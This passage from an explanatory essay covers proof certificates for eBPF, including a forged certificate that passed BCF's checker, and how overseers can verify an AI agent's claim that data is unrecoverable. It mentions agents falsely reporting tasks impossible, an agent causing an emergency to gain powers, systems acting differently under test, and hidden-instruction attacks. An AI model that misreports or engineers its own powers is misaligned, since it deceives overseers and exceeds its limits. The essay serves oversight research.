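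*[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf* (Sun, 2025) proposed adding this to Linux. The solver can have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only a checker of about 5,000. Two kinds of proof step would be enough for every proof, but the checker supports about 50 to keep proofs short. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. In tests by Cai and colleagues, 98.6% of certificates took only 12 or 13 microseconds.

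The 79% may give too broad an impression of what BCF can do. Starovoitov (2025), a maintainer of eBPF, looked through many of the roughly 1,500 program files in BCF's collection and found many similar failures. He asked which gaps in the verifier BCF closes beyond the three examples in the paper. Sun explained that 512 was the number left after removing programs that the verifier analysed in the same way. If a few patterns account for most of the rejections, the kernel developers could perhaps fix the verifier for those patterns without needing proofs. BCF does not appear to be part of the standard kernel yet.

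Other projects divide the work differently. In Proof-Carrying BPF, an earlier system by Cai and Nagarakatte, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and packs all the necessary proofs into the program file, so the kernel doesn't have to wait for a solver. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their C code, and a special compiler carries the annotations into the machine-level program for a small checker to use. An older project, ExoBPF, tried to bring proof-carrying code to eBPF, but according to Cai and colleagues, the proofs became very large and the project ended.

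### A forged proof for any program

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker. For two kinds of proof step, the checker accepted any equation the producer wrote down. These two kinds of step were also common in honest proofs, making up 7.2% of the steps in one set of tests.

Another bug was in a rule for comparing two products. Under the rule, y · a < x · a holds exactly when y and x differ, a is not zero, and y < x has the same truth value as a > 0. This is correct for ordinary integers, but processors store integers in a fixed number of bits. With signed 8-bit integers, the largest value is 127, so 64 · 2 wraps around to −128. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the comparison on the processor is −128 < 0, which is true, but it is false under the rule.

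A single false equation can be used to prove anything, and Cai and colleagues used one to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted for every formula, including one that is always true. In a test kernel, forged certificates could get unsafe programs past the safety checks. Sun had tested the checker on proofs from a real solver, using tools that look for memory errors, and found none. As with the planning checker Helve, testing on genuine proofs revealed little about how the checker handled forged ones.

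Keel, the replacement by Cai and colleagues, has a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. It also has proofs that it makes no memory errors and that its time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input. The time and memory limits come from two counters that the checker sets at the start and reduces before any work that depends on the input. If a counter would fall below zero, the checker rejects the certificate, so an attacker can waste only a limited amount of the kernel's time.

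Keel loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 program files as BCF and checked certificates 1.3 times as fast overall. The checker has about 6,600 lines of C, and the proof that this code matches its specification has 52,398 lines. AI tools, including Claude Code, helped write the proofs, which Lean then checked. The kernel still depends on the verifier to build the formula correctly. If the verifier leaves out a safety condition, a correct proof of the remaining formula won't reveal the omission.

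### Safe programs and lost databases

Proof-carrying code comes closest to certificates of no recovery in how it handles loops. Sun suggests, as future work, that users could supply a set of possible states for each part of a program. The kernel would then only check that the program's steps lead from each set into the next and that every access is safe. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a preliminary prototype of a similar scheme that handles some programs with loops. Its checker tests that an invariant holds when the loop starts, still holds after each iteration, and guarantees that every memory access is safe. These are the three conditions for a closed set, with forbidden accesses in place of goal states.

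A safety proof and a certificate of no recovery differ in which steps the set has to contain. A safety proof covers one program, with every input it might receive. Other programs may be dangerous, but that doesn't matter because the host won't run them. A certificate of no recovery has to cover every action that anyone could take. In the lost-key example, an agent could correctly prove that the script *restore, start* fails from {snap}, but that wouldn't rule out recovery, because *escrow, restore, start* works.

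A code producer can also make the proof easier by changing the program. If the producer can't prove that an array access stays within bounds, it can insert a run-time check and prove the new version safe. An agent reporting a lost database can't change the facts to make the proof easier, so some true reports will remain too hard to certify.

The host also has an easier job than the overseer because it has the complete code and can compute the formula mechanically. The overseer has no complete list, like the list of instructions in a processor's manual, of what a company, its staff and its vendors could do to recover a database. Even for eBPF, where the instructions are known, Fink considers the safety policy a central design problem because it must cover the kernel's many functions and change with them.

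The division of labour carries over to AI agents. The overseer fixes the task and computes the tests from its own copy, and the agent does the difficult search. If someone alters the certificate on the way, the checker either rejects it or accepts it as another valid proof of the same claim.

An overseer could also copy BCF's practice of requesting proofs only when its own analysis fails. The delete relaxation, for example, is fast enough to run on every report. It would confirm the original lost-key report without the agent's help, and the overseer would ask for a proof only in cases the relaxation misses, such as the security lock.

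## Using certificates to oversee a working agent

An incident leaves an overseer little time, and backups may expire while people discuss the agent's report. The overseer can prepare a fixed procedure in advance:

1. Stop the agent and withdraw its credentials. Suspend any scheduled job that deletes data or lets backups expire.
2. Copy whatever is left. Then read the current state from the systems themselves, not from the agent's description of them.
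3. Write down the goal, whose actions count, and any budget or deadline, and turn these into a task file.
4. Run a quick test such as the delete relaxation, which can confirm simple reports without the agent's help.
5. If the quick test settles nothing, give the agent and at least one planner a copy of the task file. Ask for either a recovery plan or a certificate of no recovery by a set time.
6. Check what arrives and act on it.

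Resetting the agent to an earlier point in its conversation can't replace these steps. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* that a reset doesn't undo anything the agent has written to other systems.

The request should let the agent submit either a recovery plan or a certificate that recovery is impossible, because an agent asked only for a certificate has no reason to look for a plan. Allowing both answers also makes it possible to test the checkers without extra work. No task has both a recovery plan and a valid certificate, so if the checkers accept one of each for the same task file, at least one checker has a bug.

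### What each result justifies

| Result | What it justifies | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Valid recovery plan | Rejecting the report and trying the plan step by step | Assuming that the plan will work |
| Valid certificate | Ending attempts that use only the listed actions | Deleting what is left, or giving the agent new powers |
| Neither in time | Treating the report as unconfirmed | Any conclusion about whether recovery is possible |

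Suppose the state is {snap, key} and a planner returns *restore, start*. The model may omit a condition that would make *restore* fail in reality, so the overseer should first make a second copy of the snapshot. After each step, the overseer compares the real state with the model's prediction. If they differ, the overseer corrects the model and runs the planner again.

Suppose the state is {snap} and the agent delivers the certificate for ¬live ∧ ¬key. The overseer can stop further attempts with the six listed actions, warn customers, and start rebuilding the records from other sources. Staff can look for a seventh action. Nobody should delete the encrypted snapshot to save storage, even though it is useless in the model, because the company will need it if the host later finds a spare key.

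If neither answer arrives in time, the task may have been too large or the agent too weak. The overseer should keep every copy, and can allow more time or ask for proof of a narrower claim, such as that the agent's own tools aren't enough. That proof would be a good reason to call the vendor.

Letting several agents try, and giving up if they all fail, is a poor substitute for a certificate because such failures are weak evidence that a situation is unrecoverable. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an experiment that replayed 12 saved states from failed tasks with three GPT-5.6 models. Each model could retry, verify the current result or hand over to a replacement agent, and the experiment ran every combination of state, model and action eight times, for 864 runs. The action that did best in one try of each succeeded in only 1.4% to 8.3%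 of later runs, depending on the model.

The model with the lowest success rate also gave the most consistent results. In 85.4% of comparisons, two sets of its runs agreed on which actions were best, but only because every action failed and so they all tied. In 487 of the 864 runs, the model didn't follow the recovery protocol, which doesn't show whether the state was recoverable. At a success rate of 8.3%, eight independent attempts would all fail about half the time.

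### Who gains from a false report

An agent that can't finish a task may find it easier to report that the task is impossible. False reports were very rare in the planning tests described earlier, but the systems in those tests had nothing to gain from them. People can also gain from false reports. A vendor may want to avoid a costly recovery, and an attacker demanding a ransom benefits if the victim believes the backups are useless. The checker applies the same test in every case, so the overseer doesn't have to work out anyone's motives first.

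A request for emergency powers needs more than a certificate. Suppose the agent reports that the database is lost unless it gets access to the host's key store. The overseer should ask for two things:

- a certificate that no recovery exists with the current six actions
- a recovery plan that works once the model includes the new power, such as *escrow, restore, start*

The certificate shows that the current actions aren't enough, and the plan shows that the new power would help, but neither shows that the agent itself needs the power. The host could run *escrow* and give the agent one key, which is much safer than opening the key store to an agent.

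The agent may also have caused the emergency. From {snap, key}, it could run *rotate* and then truthfully prove that it can't recover without new powers. The overseer should therefore find the point of no return in the log before granting any powers, and be suspicious of the request if the agent took that step itself.

### Testing actions before they run

An overseer can also use certificates to prevent such emergencies. For the six-action model, a backward search gave a formula that covers all six unrecoverable states:

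¬live ∧ (¬snap ∨ ¬key)

Once the checker has accepted this closed set, a filter can compute the state each proposed action would lead to and evaluate the formula there, which takes almost no time. In {snap, key}, three actions are applicable:

| Proposed action | Resulting state | Satisfies the formula? | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| restore | {live, snap, key} | no | allow |
| rotate | {snap} | yes, because *live* and *key* are false | block |
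| drop | {key} | yes, because *live* and *snap* are false | block |

The filter's response depends on the current state. While the database is live, it allows *rotate*, but it then blocks *wipe*.

The filter should block only actions that enter the set from outside. Once the database is lost, every action leads to another state in the set, so a filter that also blocked moves within the set would stop the agent from doing anything, even harmless work.

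It is safer here to assume that a doubtful recovery action such as *escrow* doesn't exist, although a report of no recovery has to allow for it. The overseer can store one formula for each assumption:

| State after the action | Lost without *escrow*? | Lost even with *escrow*? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| {live, snap, key} | no | no | allow |
| {snap} | yes | no | ask a person |
| {key} | yes | yes | block |

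### What the filter misses

A stored formula may cover only some of the unrecoverable states. If the overseer had kept only ¬live ∧ ¬key, the filter would allow *drop* in {snap, key}, because the key is still there afterwards. A planner can add formulas for other kinds of loss, but in a large model some unrecoverable states will probably remain uncovered.

The filter also depends on the model's description of each action. In the PocketOS incident, a model that treated Railway's two ways of deleting a volume as the same action would have missed that users could undo only one of them. Variables that leave out details cause similar errors. *Snap* only means that a snapshot exists, so the filter would allow *wipe* even if the snapshot were a month old and lacked all the records added since.

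Two agents can reach a lost state by each taking a step that is safe alone. In the state {live, snap, key, svc}, one agent proposes *drop*, which leads to {live, key, svc}, and the other proposes *wipe*, which leads to {snap, key}. Both resulting states are recoverable, but taking both actions leads to {key}, which is lost. The filter therefore has to handle one action at a time and test the second against the state that the first leaves.

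Random outcomes can make the filter too strict. If *restore* sometimes destroys the snapshot, one of its outcomes is {key}, and a filter that tests every outcome will block *restore* even though it is the only way back. A person then has to approve the risk or copy the snapshot first.

An alternative is to allow only states from which recovery is known to be possible. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes such a design, called black-box simplex. An advanced controller runs the system until it would, within the next two steps, reach a state from which a simpler, trusted backup controller could not recover. The backup then takes over. For the database, the backup could be a script that runs *restore* if the records are missing, then runs *start*. This script works from any state that contains *live* or both *snap* and *key*.

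In this small model, both methods allow the same states. A larger one will have states that nobody has proved either lost or recoverable. The filter lets the agent enter them and black-box simplex doesn't, so simplex is safer but interrupts more work.

### Proofs attached to agent actions

Two proposals from 2026 would have agents submit proofs with their actions, much as code producers do in proof-carrying code.

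*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, written in Lean. A language model proposes an action, and a small program checks the precondition, runs the action and checks the postcondition. This produces an action certificate. A trajectory certificate joins several of these and requires each action to start in the state where the previous one ended.

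Koomullil built a Lean version of the certificates and tested the method in a file sandbox with nine tools and five tasks. The conditions covered where a file was, who owned it, how old it was, and how many files the agent had already deleted. The original plan was to trick GPT-5 into unsafe actions through hidden instructions, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly:

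| Protection | Unsafe actions blocked | Harmless file changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Lean-checked conditions | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The method missed its target of blocking 95%. Six actions got through. Five were deletions, which the conditions allowed up to a limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, which was allowed because the rule for moving files had no condition about age. The proofs worked as intended, and the failures came from the conditions people had written. The test used only 18 hand-picked actions, so it gives at best a rough idea of how well the method would work elsewhere.

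These certificates prove that an action is permitted, but not that anyone can undo it. An agent could stay within the limit and still delete five irreplaceable files. An overseer could add the recoverability filter as another condition, though nobody appears to have tested this. It would have to be a precondition, because a postcondition is checked only after the action has run. The overseer must also write the conditions, because in Koomullil's simplified code they are fields of the certificate, and an agent that could fill in those fields could choose conditions that are always true.

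Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes short cryptographic proofs that an action follows a policy. A compiler first turns the policy into a polynomial that equals 0 when the policy holds and is positive otherwise:

| Policy | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| t = u | (t − u)² |
| φ and ψ | sum of the polynomials for φ and ψ |
| φ or ψ | product of the polynomials for φ and ψ |

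Suppose the policy for the database is that, after every action, either the records are live or the company has both the snapshot and the key. With l, s and k equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial is

(l − 1)² · ((s − 1)² + (k − 1)²)

In {snap, key}, it equals 1 × (0 + 0) = 0, so the policy holds. After *rotate*, it equals 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, so the agent can't get a valid proof for that action, apart from a tiny chance of error in the cryptography.

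The certificate lists the policy, the action and the public data, and includes the proof. The receiving system can check the proof without repeating the agent's computation, and it rejects the action if the check fails. The proof can also keep some data private. For instance, a company could prove that it holds a working key without revealing the key.

Gabbay proves that the translation from logic to polynomials is correct, but the paper contains no working system for agents and no measurements. It lists testing the compiler and measuring the resources proofs require among the remaining work. Gabbay also notes that a valid certificate doesn't show that the policy was good. Gabbay's certificates, like Koomullil's, are meant to justify taking an action. Either method would need to prove a much larger claim, covering every possible sequence of actions, to support a report that recovery is impossible.

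### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The idea of checking an untrusted AI's work with a small trusted program is part of a wider research agenda. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems in high-stakes settings should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
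- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which gives a proof or a reliable bound that the system meets the specification in that model

They mainly argue that tests can't provide this, because testers may miss a failure, conditions change after release, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof covers every case in the model, regardless of how the AI works inside.

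A certificate of no recovery has the same three parts. The task file is the world model, the set of safe states is the specification, and the checker is the verifier. But the agent proves the opposite kind of claim, that no listed action can restore safety.

The largest public effort along these lines is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped plans to fund specialised AI systems for this work because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The programme expanded its verification tools instead.

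In May 2026, the new director set out a revised plan. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, so the programme is focusing on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

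Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. For a certificate of no recovery, that means auditing the list of recovery actions, which is already the certificate's weakest part.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that such models can be good enough outside narrow settings. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues for extreme scepticism about getting strong guarantees in the near term against major AI threats. In an example quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dickson notes that engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land safely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves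 the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.90 after 100 steps but only 0.37 after 1,000. The formula also needs a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to get when the error is a forgotten recovery action, which would be missing from the list at every step.

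The second reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. That may be true, but a model inside a neural network is of little use to an overseer who can't read it.

The third reply, which seems the strongest, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible. Replit's user got only a claim that a rollback was impossible. If the claim had come with a list of recovery actions, someone could have noticed that the rollback function was missing from it.

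*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be reliable without being precise. It may be enough to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could test whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the whole body.

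Reports that recovery is impossible involve the same trade-off, because each doubtful recovery action added to the list can leave more true reports unconfirmed. In an open-ended setting, the list may have to include so many actions that the checker never accepts any report.

In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that people should design systems to be verifiable. Untrusted AIs could then submit designs and actions with proofs for trusted systems to check. Another reader objects that good design helps only with some claims. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows its own memory. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server, because the proof would have to describe every system the program might affect.

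### Databases, robots and the open web

Some settings are much easier to model than others:

| Setting | What the overseer can list | What is easy to miss | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | copies, keys, commands | vendor backups, copies on staff computers | certificates and filters |
| Cloud permissions | roles and who can grant them | the provider's account recovery, old access tokens | certificates and filters |
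| Robots | joint angles, fixed obstacles | people who can move things, soft or slippery objects | geometric proofs, with a backup controller |
| Open web tasks | the agent's own tool calls | archives, recipients, other people's servers | approval before acting, and certificates for a few permanent effects |

Cloud permissions are well suited to certificates because the rules are already written in a formal language. Suppose only an administrator can appoint another administrator, and an agent removes the last one. The states without an administrator form a closed set, so the certificate is one short formula. The audit mainly needs to check whether the provider's support staff can appoint an administrator, since that power would play the same role as *escrow*.

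Certificates are harder to produce for robots because physical contact is difficult to describe exactly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained entirely in simulation. Its developers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the approximation has no proven error limit. A proof that a robot can't free its arm would need such a limit if the arm could escape by pushing against something soft.

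On the open web, an overseer can rarely rule out that someone could help undo a loss. If an agent deletes a public article, a stranger may have saved a copy. Some losses, such as a leak of private messages, are still easy to certify without a model of the whole web, because nobody can reverse them. For most other web tasks, asking for a recovery plan before the agent acts seems more useful.

### How little anyone has tested

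*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It found that the field concentrates more on storing and retrieving this information than on governing it, giving it up or recovering from errors, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". The paper proposes AOEP-v0, a test still at the pilot stage, which scores how agents change and repair stored information instead of how well they answer questions.

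El Hamraoui and colleagues built one of the closest things to an automated version of the overseer's procedure. When an agent has strayed from its task, a separate small language model works backwards through the agent's log, lists what the agent changed, and uses the tools' documentation to judge whether each change is reversible. The current version allows a rollback only if the agent changed nothing while it was off task, and otherwise refers the incident to a person.

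In tests on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the small model generally made correct decisions when told roughly where the trouble had started. But it doesn't prove its judgements, and the definition of "irreversible" covers only operations available to the agent, so a spare key at the host wouldn't count as a way to recover. An overseer could keep this design but ask for a plan or a certificate instead of relying on the model's judgement about reversibility.

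Nobody appears to have tested certificates of no recovery with a working agent. Researchers could start by damaging copies of real systems and destroying every route to recovery in only half of them. They could then count how many true reports the agents certify in time and how many false ones the overseer accepts. Some of the recoverable systems should have a route that the agent's documentation doesn't mention, such as a vendor's offsite backup, to test whether the overseer's audit finds recovery actions that the agent has missed.
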